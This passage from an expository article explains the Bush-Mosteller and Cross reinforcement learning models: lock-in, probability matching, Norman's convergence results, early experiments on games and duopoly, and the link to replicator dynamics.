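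*Lock-in* is convergence to always taking one action, whether or not it is the best one. Its probability is easiest to calculate when the worse action always pays the same amount, u. Let q be the starting probability of that action. Each time the learner takes it, the probability of the better action shrinks by the factor 1 − θu. After n such trials in a row, the probability of the worse action is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − θu)ⁿ. The chance of taking it on every trial for ever is the product of these terms over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

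∏ [1 − (1 − q)(1 − θu)ⁿ].

If q is 0.5 and θu is 0.5, the terms are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, and their product is about 0.29. The product stays positive, even with infinitely many terms below 1, because the terms approach 1 so quickly that their shortfalls from 1 add up to a finite total, (1 − q)/θu. If θu is 0.1 instead, the terms climb more slowly, starting with 0.5, 0.55 and 0.595, and the product is only about 0.003.

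The payoff of the better action does not appear in the formula, because a learner that never takes that action never receives its payoff. Suppose θ is 1, the better action always pays 1 and the worse always pays 0.5. A learner that tried the better action once would be certain to repeat it, but 29% of learners never try it. With smaller steps, the product underestimates the probability of getting stuck on the worse action, since a learner can also get stuck after trying the better one a few times.

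### Why slow learning is safer

The psychologist M. Frank Norman worked out how likely reward-inaction learners are to settle on the worse action. Users of the rule had assumed that slow learners rarely do so, and Norman's *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (1968) set out to give the first proof.

Each rat's probability of turning left always ends at 0 or 1, the model's two absorbing states. If both arms offer food equally often, the expected change in this probability is zero, so the average across a group of rats stays the same. If that average starts at 0.5, half the rats must end up always turning left and the other half always turning right. In general, when the arms offer food equally often, a rat's chance of always choosing a given arm in the end equals its starting probability of choosing that arm, whatever the learning rate.

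When one arm is better, Norman traps the chance of locking in on the worse one between two values of the expression

(e^(kq/θ) − 1)/(e^(k/θ) − 1),

where q is again the starting probability of the worse action and e is about 2.718. The number k depends only on the ratio of the two success rates. For a ratio of 2, as in the maze with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, k is about 1.26 for the upper bound and 1.59 for the lower. The table gives the results for rats that start at 0.5. Its third column uses Norman's formula for the average number of times a learner switches between arms before it settles. The last column shows how long the probability of the better arm would take to reach 0.95 if it followed the expected motion exactly.

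| Learning rate | Chance of locking in on the worse arm | Average number of switches | Trials to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% to 22% | about 2 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 1.8% to 4.1% | about 10 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% to 0.19% | about 23 | 73 |

Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time the rat needs to learn, but it reduces the chance of a permanent mistake to roughly its square. If the rat will run the maze thousands of times, the lower risk is worth the extra time. For a rat that will run it only 20 times, spending most of those trials undecided is a bigger problem than the risk of locking in the wrong choice.

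Norman also proved that the chance of lock-in depends on the success rates only through their ratio. Rats facing rates of 0.08 and 0.04 are as likely to settle on the wrong arm as rats facing 0.8 and 0.4. Failures don't change the rat's choice probabilities, so lowering both rates by the same factor only increases the number of trials it takes to settle.

A learning rate that is safe in one maze can be risky in another. If the success rates are 0.44 and 0.4, Norman's bounds put the chance that the rat will settle on the worse arm at about 28% for a learning rate of 0.1, compared with less than 0.2% in the original maze. The mistake is permanent, though the rat loses less reward per trial when the success rates are this close.

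The risk of locking in on the worse arm also rises if the rats start with different probabilities of choosing it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, and half the rats start with a probability of 0.3 and half with 0.7. The average is still 0.5, but between 4.7% and 8% of the group will lock in on the worse arm, compared with at most 4.1% when all start at 0.5. This is because starting at 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises a rat's risk by more than starting at 0.3 lowers it. Norman suggested that this might explain why, in one experiment, slightly more real rats settled on the worse side than simulated rats, which had all started at 0.5.

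Oyarzun and Sarin extend the case for slow learning to any finite number of actions and any payoffs within fixed limits. Their theorem covers rules that, on average, always shift the learner towards the best actions. If that average shift doesn't fade to zero while the learner still takes both good and bad actions, a slow enough learner converges to the best actions with high probability. That probability is below 1 at every learning rate, so some risk of lock-in remains.

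### When failure counts against an action

A reward-penalty learner can escape from a bad habit, because each failure makes the habit weaker. The same mechanism wears away good habits too.

Suppose that actions 1 and 2 fail with probabilities c₁ and c₂, and that success and failure have the same learning rate, θ. If p is the probability of action 1, two events move p towards 1: a success with action 1, and a failure with action 2. Their combined probability is p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₂. Every other trial moves p towards 0. The expected change is θ times the difference between that combined probability and p, which simplifies to

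θ[(1 − p)c₂ − pc₁].

The expected change in p is zero when p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). In the maze, left turns fail 20% of the time and right turns 60%, so this happens at p = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. At that point, a rat makes a failed left turn on 15% of trials (0.75 × 0.2) and a failed right turn on another 15% (0.25 × 0.6), and their effects cancel out. Above 0.75, the probability of the better action falls on average, so this rule is not monotone in the sense of Börgers and colleagues.

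Because the expected change is a linear function of p, the average p across many rats follows it exactly. With a learning rate of 0.2, the gap between this average and 0.75 shrinks by 16% on each trial. The rats eventually find food on 70% of trials, compared with 60% if they turned at random and 80% if they always turned left.

With a lower learning rate, the average of p still tends to 0.75 and individual rats stay closer to it, so they still do not settle on the best action. Norman's *Limiting Distributions for Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models* (1966) shows that, for small learning rates, the long-run distribution of p is approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the learning rate. In the maze, the standard deviation is about 0.16 for a learning rate of 0.2 and about 0.08 for a learning rate of 0.05.

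Weakening the response to failure helps. If β, the learning rate for failure, is a tenth of θ, the effects of success and failure balance when p is about 0.95. Such a rat finds food on about 78% of trials and never gets permanently stuck, but if it has a bad habit, it needs more failures to break it.

### Which versions settle and which keep moving

Norman's theory of what he called *distance diminishing* models covers both kinds of long-run behaviour. Suppose two rats have a learning rate of 0.2, and their probabilities of turning left are 0.3 and 0.7. If both turn left and find food, those probabilities rise to 0.44 and 0.76. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32 because a linear operator multiplies every gap by its slope, here 0.8. A model is distance diminishing if no event widens such gaps and if, from any starting point, some possible run of events narrows them.

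Norman (1968), in *Some Convergence Theorems for Stochastic Learning Models with Distance Diminishing Operators*, applies this idea to a learner with two actions, where either action can lead to an event that favours itself or the other. A state in which the learner is certain to choose one action is absorbing if that action never leads to an event that moves the learner away from that state. Norman proves that the absorbing states determine the learner's long-run behaviour.

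| Absorbing states | Example | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 and 1 | Reward-inaction, where both actions sometimes succeed | The learner locks in on one action, and chance and the starting point determine which |
| Only one of them | Reward-penalty, where one action never fails and the other sometimes does | The learner always ends up taking the action that never fails |
| Neither | Reward-penalty, where both actions sometimes fail | The learner keeps taking both actions, and its starting point stops mattering |

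Norman calls models of the last kind *ergodic*. That row has one exception. If the learning rate is 1 and every event favours the action not taken, the learner alternates between the two actions.

The middle row is the only case in which reward-penalty learning is guaranteed to settle on the best action. If left turns always produce food and right turns sometimes don't, a reward-penalty rat will eventually turn left every time, whatever its learning rate. Norman also shows that the average number of right turns it makes along the way is finite. A reward-inaction rat in the same maze could still settle permanently on turning right if it sometimes found food there.

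### Probability matching

In the lamp-guessing task, which many experiments with people used, the lamp that lights up reinforces the correct guess even when the person made the other one. Suppose the experimenter lights the left lamp on 70% of trials. If p is the probability of guessing "left", it rises by θ(1 − p) on 70% of trials and falls by θp on the other 30%. The expected change is

0.7θ(1 − p) − 0.3θp = θ(0.7 − p).

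The average guess therefore moves towards 0.7, the frequency of the lamp itself. *Probability matching* means choosing an option as often as it is the correct one. For a lamp that lights with probability π and learners who start at p₁, Norman and Yellott (1966), in *Probability matching*, give the average on trial n as

π − (π − p₁)(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Starting at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, the average reaches 0.63 on trial 11 and 0.69 on trial 31.

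A learner that matches is correct less often than one that always guesses "left", which would be correct on 70% of trials. The matching learner guesses "left" on 70% of trials and is correct on 70% of those, and it guesses "right" on the other 30% and is correct on 30% of those, so it is correct on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of all trials. The formula is a special case of reward-penalty learning, since guessing "left" fails with probability 0.3 and guessing "right" with probability 0.7, and 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) is 0.7.

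The prediction holds for individuals as well as for the group average. In an example from Norman's theory of ergodic models, a lamp lights on 75% of trials and the person guessing learns slowly. Over 400 trials starting at trial 100, there is only about a 1% chance that the person's share of guesses for that lamp will differ from 75% by 8 percentage points or more.

A small change in procedure can change the model's prediction from matching to lock-in. Suppose food is in the left arm of a maze on 70% of trials and in the right arm on the rest. In some experiments, a rat that picks the empty arm may go back and eat from the other one. Norman points out that if this meal has the same effect as a correct first choice, the model predicts matching. If the experimenter instead removes the rat after a wrong turn, and the empty arm has no effect on it, the rat follows the reward-inaction rule. With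 a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial 0.5 probability of choosing each arm, it then has less than a 0.1% chance of locking in on the worse arm. Experiments of this second kind did consistently produce very high rates of choosing the better side.

Norman and Yellott asked how much matching depends on the operator being linear. They considered rules that treat the two lamps alike and in which the next probability depends only on the present one and on which lamp lights up. Some nonlinear rules of this kind also lead to matching, though the examples they gave are contrived. For instance, a rule with a learning rate of 0.8 can have almost any shape for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, because the learner's probability is never in that range after the first trial.

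Only linear rules meet a stricter condition, which is that a group whose average p starts at π keeps that average on every later trial, however widely the individuals differ. If the left lamp raises p by h(p), the right lamp lowers it by h(1 − p), because the rule treats the lamps alike. When everyone starts at exactly π, the average stays there only if πh(π) = (1 − π)h(1 − π). When half the group instead starts slightly above π and half equally far below, the average stays at π only if h(1 − p)/p is the same for both halves. Since π and the size of the split can take any values, this ratio must be a constant, θ. Therefore h(p) = θ(1 − p), which is the linear rule.

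A learner can choose an option at the matching frequency even when its choice probability on a given trial is far from the matching value. A fast learner's probability may swing between 0.4 and 0.95 and still average 0.7. In *Probability matching and reinforcement learning*, Rivas (2013) finds that reinforcement learning can produce matching in choice frequencies, and that sufficiently slow learning also produces it in choice probabilities. This agrees with Norman's result that the spread of the choice probability shrinks as the learning rate falls. Rivas also proves that no quasi-linear rule behaves optimally in every environment where the learner sees the reward the other option would have given. In the lamp task, then, this extra information does not make such a learner optimal.

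### Aspirations that follow experience

The aspiration version can behave like any of the learners above, depending on how its aspiration level A compares with the payoffs. Suppose the left arm always gives a payoff of 0.8 and the right arm always gives 0.4.

- If A is 0.2, both arms satisfy the rat, and it may lock in on either.
- If A is 0.6, only the left arm satisfies it, and it ends up always turning left.
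- If A is 1, both arms disappoint it. The right arm disappoints it three times as much, but the rat still keeps leaving the left arm, and the pushes balance when it turns left about 63% of the time.

A modeller who knows the payoffs can choose a good value for A, but the learner doesn't know them. One remedy is to let A move towards the payoffs the learner receives. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, find that this can improve long-run performance, because it stops the learner from being dissatisfied with even its best option. In the last case above, A would fall from 1 as the rat gained experience. Once A fell below 0.8, the left arm would count as a success.

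Börgers and Sarin also find a lasting drawback when payoffs vary. In the earlier maze, the rat finds food, worth 1, on 80% of left turns and 40% of right turns. Its average payoff lies between 0 and 1, and so does an aspiration level that tracks it. Food therefore always counts as a success and an empty arm as a failure. Even a rat that turned left every time would find no food on one trial in five, and each failure would push it towards the right arm. If A has settled at the rat's average payoff and learning is slow, the effects of success and failure balance when the rat turns left about 69% of the time. With A fixed at 0, a slow learner would almost certainly end up turning left every time.

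Börgers and Sarin call this a probability matching effect. Adjusting the aspiration level can remove dissatisfaction caused by expecting too much but not by bad luck, because the rule responds to one payoff at a time.

A learner with a better memory can avoid the problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study a decision maker that judges each action by its past results. Its aspiration level is "realistic", meaning that it almost always moves towards the best average performance so far, and "ambitious", meaning that it rises above that average infinitely often. These rises keep the decision maker trying other actions, and averaging limits the effect of a run of bad luck. In a repeated choice between options with fixed but unknown odds, this decision maker learns to maximise expected utility. It needs a record of how each action has performed, which the Bush-Mosteller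 learner does not have.

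## How did the model enter game theory and economics?

The model reached game theory within a year of its publication. Merrill Flood, the RAND mathematician who had suggested measuring a rat's learning constants, wanted a way to play games whose payoffs the player does not know. Game theorists could advise a player only after somebody had written down the payoff matrix. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, Flood (1952) thought that most real situations were too complicated for anyone to write one down, and that even in simpler situations collecting the data was nearly always impractical.

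### Flood's stat-rat

Flood's player knows how many strategies it has and the range of possible payoffs. It learns everything else from its own choices and the payoffs it receives. Flood scaled each payoff to lie between 0 and 1 and treated it as the chance of winning one unit, so a payoff of 0.7 became a 70% chance of a win. This leaves the average payoff unchanged and makes every play a success or a failure, the kind of event Bush and Mosteller's operators describe.

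He called this player the "stat-rat" because its learning rates came from Bush and Mosteller's estimates for real rats. If p is the probability of the strategy it has just played, then

- after a win, p becomes p + 0.1(1 − p) − 0.01p;
- after a loss, p becomes p + 0.01(1 − p).

A loss therefore makes a strategy slightly more likely. When p is 0.1, a win adds 0.089 and a loss adds 0.009.

The stat-rat can also fail to choose, which Flood called "thinking". The 0.01p that a strategy loses after a win is added to the probability of thinking, which takes up about a tenth of the stat-rat's steps in the long run. Thinking also makes further thinking more likely, and Flood reports a proof by Ted Harris that the stat-rat must eventually think for ever. The proof uses the same kind of infinite product as the lock-in formula in the previous section. With Flood's learning rates, however, the chance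 that a given step begins an endless run of thinking is far below one in a trillion.

Flood tested the stat-rat on a game with nine strategies, each with a fixed chance of winning. The stat-rat began with a probability of 0.1 for each strategy and 0.1 for thinking, and it played ten runs. In nine of them, by trial 200, it was using the best strategy about 90% of the time and thinking the rest of the time. The table shows its chance of winning when it next chose a strategy.

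| Trial | Average of the nine successful runs | Remaining run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 36% |
| 100 | 91% | 36% |
| 200 | 93% | 36% |

The remaining run had settled on a poor strategy by trial 50. Wins and losses both shifted probability to that strategy from the other eight, so neither could weaken the habit. This is the lock-in that Norman later analysed, though ten runs are too few to estimate how often it happens.

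Two experts in the relevant mathematics, identified as RB and AM, played a similar game of 1,000 plays. Flood credits them with 719 and 715 wins, or about 72% each. They settled permanently on strategy 9 after 133 and 204 plays, and he calculated their later wins from that strategy's expected success.

These totals can't be compared directly with the stat-rat's because the payoffs were different. If RB's chosen strategy had won 93% of the time, the last 867 plays alone would have produced about 806 wins. Flood doubted that the stat-rat would match the experts, but he had not run enough trials to test this.

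He also considered how to play against a stat-rat. Suppose the game is matching pennies and the opponent wins when the coins differ. An opponent who knows the stat-rat's rule and starting probabilities can calculate which face the stat-rat is more likely to show next, and show the other. This opponent wins more than half the time on average, whereas the equilibrium strategy wins exactly half. A stat-rat can do badly against an opponent who knows its rule, even if it would do well against one whose strategy is fixed.

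Flood proved one encouraging result for a modified stat-rat that never gets stuck thinking. Against opponents with fixed strategies, its expected payoff never falls from one play to the next if wins have a large enough effect compared with losses. But he called his paper "very preliminary" and ended it by saying that a process of this kind seemed "very unlikely" to describe human learning adequately.

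### Were the learners irrational?

At a seminar in Santa Monica in the summer of 1952, the psychologist William Estes reported experiments in which people matched probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it was correct. Some game theorists in the audience called this irrational, because always choosing the more likely option gives more correct answers.

Flood (1952) records his two replies in *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment*. The first was that people may not want to maximise their average score. One of his subjects had remarked that her only hope of a perfect score was to guess the rare outcome sometimes and be lucky. The second was that people may suspect a pattern or a change in the odds, which they could not discover by always making the same choice.

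In Flood's pilot experiments, people chose repeatedly between punchboard columns that won at different fixed rates. They seemed to try the poorer columns more when they believed the odds might change. Flood thought the evidence was too weak to support or reject his hypothesis. The experiments did show how hard it is to call a choice irrational without knowing what the person wants and believes.

The people in Estes's experiments had no money at stake. In his review of *Decision Processes*, the book that came out of the seminar, Suppes (1955) asked whether they would have behaved the same way if they had. He soon began his own experiments with Richard Atkinson.

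### Two learners in one game

Suppes and Atkinson wanted to derive the behaviour of two players from the rules that describe one. Each player would still learn from success and failure, but the other player's choices would affect the odds of success. They first thought of this as a contest between learning theory and game theory, but then decided to start with the lamp-guessing task, where learning theory had already predicted behaviour well, and move gradually towards real games.

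In the first experiment of *An Analysis of Two-Person Game Situations in Terms of Statistical Learning Theory*, Atkinson and Suppes (1958) ran 120 Stanford students in pairs for 200 trials. Each student pressed one of two keys to predict which of two lamps would light. The experimenters told the students that they were working on independent problems, but the pair's choices jointly determined each student's chance of being correct. Exactly one student in each pair was correct on every trial, which made the game *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

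The experiment had three versions. In the "mixed" version, player A's chances of being correct were as follows.

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **A chooses 2** | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The *minimax strategy* gives a player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, a pair of minimax strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In this game, A's minimax strategy is to choose 1 with probability 1/3, and B's is to choose 1 with probability 5/6.

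The learning rule makes a different prediction. Atkinson and Suppes used the reward-penalty version with the same learning rate for right and wrong guesses, so a wrong guess reinforces the other key. Let x and y be the long-run shares of trials on which A and B choose 1, and let z be the share on which both do. A's average probability of choosing 1 stops changing when choice 1 is reinforced on a share x of the trials:

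x = z/3 + (x − z) + (y − z)/2 + 5(1 − x − y + z)/6.

Each term is the frequency of one pair of choices multiplied by the chance that it reinforces choice 1 for A. In the last pair, for instance, both choose 2. A is then wrong five times in six, and each mistake reinforces choice 1. The equation simplifies to 5x + 2y + 2z = 5. The same reasoning for B gives 4y + 4z = 1 + 5x. Doubling the first equation and substituting the second leaves 15x = 9, so x is 0.6.

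A should therefore choose 1 on 60% of trials, whatever the two learning rates are. How often B chooses 1 depends on the learning rates, because they affect how often both players choose 1 on the same trial. To predict B's percentage, Atkinson and Suppes used a simpler model in which each player's choice depends on a single stimulus. Each time a player's other choice is reinforced, the player switches to it with a fixed probability, and otherwise repeats the same choice. This model also predicts 60% for A, and it predicts 63.3% for B if both players learn at the same rate.

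The table compares the predictions with the students' choices over the last 60 trials. In the "pure" and "sure" versions, the minimax strategy is to choose 1 on every trial.

| Version | Player | Predicted share of choice 1 | Observed share | Minimax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.333 |
| Mixed | B | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.833 |
| Pure | A | 0.667 | 0.670 | 1 |
| Pure | B | 0.611 | 0.602 | 1 |
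| Sure | A | 0.667 | 0.606 | 1 |
| Sure | B | 0.700 | 0.731 | 1 |

Five of the six observed shares did not differ significantly from the predictions. The exception was player A in the sure version, and that difference stopped being significant once Atkinson and Suppes allowed the two players to have different learning rates. The minimax strategy predicted the students' choices badly. Even in the versions where it required always choosing 1, no student chose 1 on more than 84% of the last trials.

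The students could have done better. If B chose 1 on 64.9% of trials regardless of what A did, A would have been correct about 57% of the time by always choosing 1, compared with about 49% with the observed mixture.

But this was hardly a fair test of game theory, and Atkinson and Suppes did not present it as one, since the students didn't know they were playing a game. The simpler model also failed to predict the order of choices. On every trial, one player was correct, and in that model a correct player repeats their choice, so both players should never switch at once. In the experiment, both switched after 10% to 31% of trials, depending on the version and on what they had just chosen. The linear rule can predict the same average choices as the simpler model, but it allows double switches because each player chooses at random on every trial.

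In a second experiment, reported in *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games*, Atkinson and Suppes told students that their results depended on each other's choices. Both players could now be correct on the same trial, or both wrong. One of the games had a single equilibrium, in which each player chose 1 20% of the time. The learning model predicted that player A would choose 1 55% of the time and player B 28%, and the students did so 55% and 25% of the time. The linear rule predicts the same averages. Player A did not come close to equilibrium despite knowing there was an opponent, though neither player ever saw the payoff matrix. In later experiments, some players were told about the matrix or received money, and Suppes and Atkinson acknowledge that problems arose as the task came very close to a real game.

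### Two firms setting a price

Suppes and Carlsmith (1962) made the link with economics explicit in *Experimental Analysis of a Duopoly Situation*. They asked 20 pairs of students to act as the firms in a duopoly, a market with only two sellers. Over 200 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year, each student set a price of 4 or 6 for identical calculating machines. Eight customers would buy at the low price and six at the high one, and neither firm could supply more than six machines. If the prices were equal, customers chose between the firms at random. The table gives average revenues, with the row firm's first.

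| | Other firm charges 6 | Other firm charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 6** | 18, 18 | 9, 24 |
| **Charge 4** | 24, 9 | 16, 16 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the high price as cooperation and the low price as defection. This time, the students' pay depended on their profits.

Suppes and Carlsmith again used a model with one stimulus for each player. The chance that a firm repeats its price rises linearly with the revenue it has just received, and the line for the high price differs from the line for the low one. This model is related to the Bush-Mosteller model but differs from it because each firm carries forward a price instead of a choice probability. Under the fitted model, both firms keep switching prices at random indefinitely, and only the long-run frequencies are stable.

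The students were more likely to repeat a price after it earned a higher revenue, which agrees with the model's general idea. Telling half of the pairs what price the other firm had set made almost no difference to their average behaviour, which favours a model in which players respond mainly to their own payoffs.

The model fit the details less well. In the first 100 rounds, when both firms had charged 4, both did so again 72% of the time, compared with 67% in the model. In the second 100 rounds, these figures were 88% and 83%. Suppes and Carlsmith had estimated the model's four constants from the same data, which gave it an advantage, but a statistical test still rejected it for both halves of the experiment. They argued that with 2,000 observations in each half, the test would detect even small errors.

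A more serious problem is that the students' behaviour was still changing when the experiment ended. The probabilities fitted to the second half imply that both firms would eventually charge 4 in about three-quarters of rounds. By the end the students were already charging 4 more often than that, and the frequency was rising towards the Nash equilibrium, in which both firms always charge 4. Suppes and Carlsmith conceded that, if this continued, they would have to let the model's constants change over time. They also pointed out that 200 quarters is 50 years, longer than any real market would stay the same.

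Only one pair kept both prices high for a long stretch, about 40 rounds. Suppes and Carlsmith suspected that experienced economists or businesspeople might have cooperated more in such a simple market. But they argued that a manager in a complicated market can't work out the result of each price in advance and has to try one and react to what happens, as the students did.

### Payoffs that set the size of the step

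In the lamp experiments, a guess was either right or wrong. Atkinson and Suppes admitted that their models could not represent different kinds of reward, such as larger or smaller payments. This is a serious gap for a theory of firms, because a firm's profit varies with the price it sets, and the firm is not shown which price would have been correct.

*A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (Cross, 1973) filled the gap with the Cross rule described earlier, in which the size of the payoff sets the size of the step. The rule also works with any number of prices. In the lamp task, a wrong guess reinforced the only alternative, but a seller who earns a disappointing profit at one of ten prices cannot tell from it which of the other nine to try.

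Cross used probability matching as an introductory example and then applied the model to a monopolist, the only seller in its market. In the textbook account, a monopolist calculates the most profitable price from its *demand curve*, which shows how much customers will buy at each price. Cross's firm does not know its demand curve and learns from the profits it receives.

Suppose, for example, that a firm makes a profit of 200 when it charges 5 and 350 when it charges 8. Dividing by 500, which the modeller takes as the largest possible profit, gives payoffs of 0.4 and 0.7. The learning rate is 0.2, and each price starts with a probability of 0.5. If the firm charges 8, the probability of charging 8 again rises to 0.57. If it charges 5, the probability of charging 5 again rises to 0.54. Because the increase is larger for 8, the probability of charging 8 rises by 0.015 on average in the first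 period.

The same firm adjusts slowly when its market changes. Suppose it has come to charge 8 with probability 0.99, and demand then falls so that 8 brings a profit of 100 and 5 brings 180. The firm should now switch, but it tries the lower price only about once in a hundred periods, and each profit at the old price still reinforces that price. If the probability changed by exactly its expected amount each period, the firm would need about 145 periods, or 36 years if each period is a quarter, to become as likely to charge 5 as 8. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but raise the risk of lock-in.

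An economist who assumed that the firm was maximising profit would struggle to explain why it kept the old price. Cross's article then covers firms in disequilibrium, which have not adjusted to their market, and ends with a note on rules of thumb. He later extended the approach in a book, *A Theory of Adaptive Economic Behavior*, where he argues that psychological learning theory can reconcile the economist's assumption of optimisation with everyday evidence that people and firms do not behave optimally in the short run.

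Koenker (2019), in *The Ignorant Monopolist Redux*, studied a monopolist that adjusts its price to maximise its profits over time, with later profits counting for less. Its price settles so quickly that it learns about demand only near the price it ends up charging. Cross's assumption of ignorance is therefore reasonable even for a firm more capable than a simple learner, though this doesn't show that such a firm learns by his rule.

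### Why economists returned to the model

Suppes and Carlsmith complained in 1962 that much of economic theory lacked a detailed account of how a market reaches equilibrium. Game theory had the same gap, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not specify how players who start elsewhere would reach it.

One possible explanation is that the players reach an equilibrium by reasoning. This requires them to know the payoffs and predict what the others will do, and reasoning doesn't always give one answer. If two drivers meet on a road without rules, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. Neither driver can tell from the payoffs alone which one the other expects. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but if the opponent shows heads half the time, a player wins equally often with any mixture of heads and tails. The player therefore has no direct incentive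 to choose the mixture that equilibrium requires.

Economists turned to models of learning in the 1990s, and the Bush-Mosteller model offered a useful extreme case because its players know almost nothing about the game and do not reason about each other. If they still reach an equilibrium, then reaching it in that game does not require the knowledge and reasoning that theorists had assumed. If they do not, the model gives a specific alternative prediction that an experiment can test.

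Alvin Roth and Ido Erev compared a rule related to the Bush-Mosteller model with the choices of people who played the same games many times in laboratories. In a later review of such work, *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (2007), Erev and Roth conclude that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how people learn in some settings with several players. In theoretical work in 1997, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected the Cross rule with the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory.

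## What happens when every player in a game uses the rule?

A player's odds in a game usually change as the other players learn, whereas a rat in a maze can face the same odds on every trial. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the expected payoff from cooperating depends on the other player's current probability of cooperating.

For the Cross rule, the earlier formula for the expected motion still holds on each trial, as long as the payoffs are averaged over what the opponent might do. If xᵢ is the first player's probability of taking action i, and y is the list of the second player's probabilities, then

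expected change in xᵢ = θxᵢ[uᵢ(y) − ū(x, y)].

Here uᵢ(y) is the average payoff of action i against this opponent, and ū(x, y) is the first player's average payoff over all its actions. The second player's probabilities follow the same formula with the roles exchanged.

Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 each cooperate half the time. Cooperating then earns 0.375 on average and defecting earns 0.625, so the average payoff ū is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, each player's probability of cooperating falls by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.03.

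Biologists use almost the same formula for evolution. Suppose that xᵢ is the share of a large population that uses strategy i, and that animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring. The shares then follow the *replicator dynamics*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. For a game with two players, the equation describes two populations whose members meet each other, such as buyers and sellers. The right-hand side is the expected motion of a Cross learner divided by θ.

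### The theorem of Börgers and Sarin

The learners' expected motion follows a formula similar to the one for evolving populations, but real learners move at random around that average, so the similarity doesn't prove that they behave like evolving populations. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that this randomness disappears when learning is slow enough.

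In their theorem, one unit of time lasts 1/θ trials, and the players start at the same point as the replicator path. For any finite time t, the probability that the players are further from the replicator path than any given margin, however small, goes to 0 as θ shrinks towards 0 and the number of trials, n, grows so that nθ approaches t.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting pays 0.25 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. The replicator equation for the probability of cooperating, x, is therefore

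dx/dt = −0.25x(1 − x).

This takes x from 0.5 to 0.01 in about 18.4 units of time, which is 1,840 trials with a learning rate of 0.01 and 18,400 trials with a rate of 0.001. By the theorem, if θ is small enough, almost every pair will be close to 0.01 at that time. Both players will then be near mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium, although neither knows the payoffs or that there is another player.

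The noise averages out because slow learners take many small steps before their probabilities change much. *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning* gives this explanation for a related rule, under which the players in effect average their payoffs over many rounds while their strategies stay almost fixed.

On each trial, a player's probability moves within an interval of length θ, so the variance of that move is at most θ²/4. Departures from the expected motion on different trials are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Over 1/θ trials, the noise therefore has a variance of at most θ/4 and a standard deviation of at most √θ/2. This limit on the standard deviation is 0.05 for 100 trials with a learning rate of 0.01, and 0.005 for 10,000 trials with a rate of 0.0001. The expected motion covers about the same distance in both cases.

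Early errors can also grow, because a player who strays from the path changes the payoffs that both players receive afterwards. Over a fixed time t, the errors grow by at most a fixed factor, so a small enough learning rate θ keeps them small. But that factor can grow exponentially with t, so a θ that keeps the players near the path for 20 units of time may be far too high for 200.

Börgers and Sarin describe their result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. A biologist's proof that a population will approach some mixture of strategies also applies, for a while, to two slow learners who each mix strategies. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that later researchers extended this link between learning and evolution to some games with several stages or changing conditions.

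The result depends on the version of the rule. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also studied cases that do not meet their conditions, and found that a probability matching effect then joins the replicator dynamics. The aspiration version shows how this can happen. With two actions, let p be the probability of one of them, and let the shortfall be the size of a negative stimulus, or 0 if the stimulus is positive. The expected change in p is the replicator term, with stimuli in place of payoffs, plus

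learning rate × (1 − 2p) × average shortfall.

This extra term pushes p towards 0.5, and it vanishes only if p is already there or no outcome disappoints the player.

### Learners can stop where the path does not

The theorem covers any finite time, but not play that continues for ever with the same learning rate. A Cross learner never returns to an action whose probability is zero, so every *pure outcome*, in which each player always takes one action, is an absorbing state, even if it is not a Nash equilibrium.

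Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Each time both players cooperate, they receive 0.75, and each player's probability of defecting shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.75θ. If both start at 0.5, the chance that they cooperate on every trial for ever is the infinite product

∏ [1 − 0.5(1 − 0.75θ)ⁿ]², for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The formula includes a square because both players must cooperate each time. The product is about 18% for a learning rate of 1 and 4% for a rate of 0.5, but less than one in a million for a rate of 0.1. The overall chance of ending in mutual cooperation is higher, because a pair can also reach it after a few defections. These players keep cooperating because they were lucky early on and stopped trying defection, which would have given them a higher payoff, not because they learned to trust each other.

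The scale of the payoffs determines which outcomes can become permanent. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates against a defector receives 0, which reinforces nothing. The exploited player eventually defects, receives 0.25 or more, and becomes more likely to defect again. On the alternative scale described earlier, the exploited player receives 0.5 each time, which reinforces cooperation, so play can settle into one player always cooperating and the other always defecting.

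The approximation does last longer near some equilibria. In a *strict* Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, any player who switched alone would do worse. In *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, Ianni studies a related kind of reinforcement learning and finds that the error stays small near such an equilibrium over any length of time. The replicator path converges quickly there, so errors shrink before they can build up.

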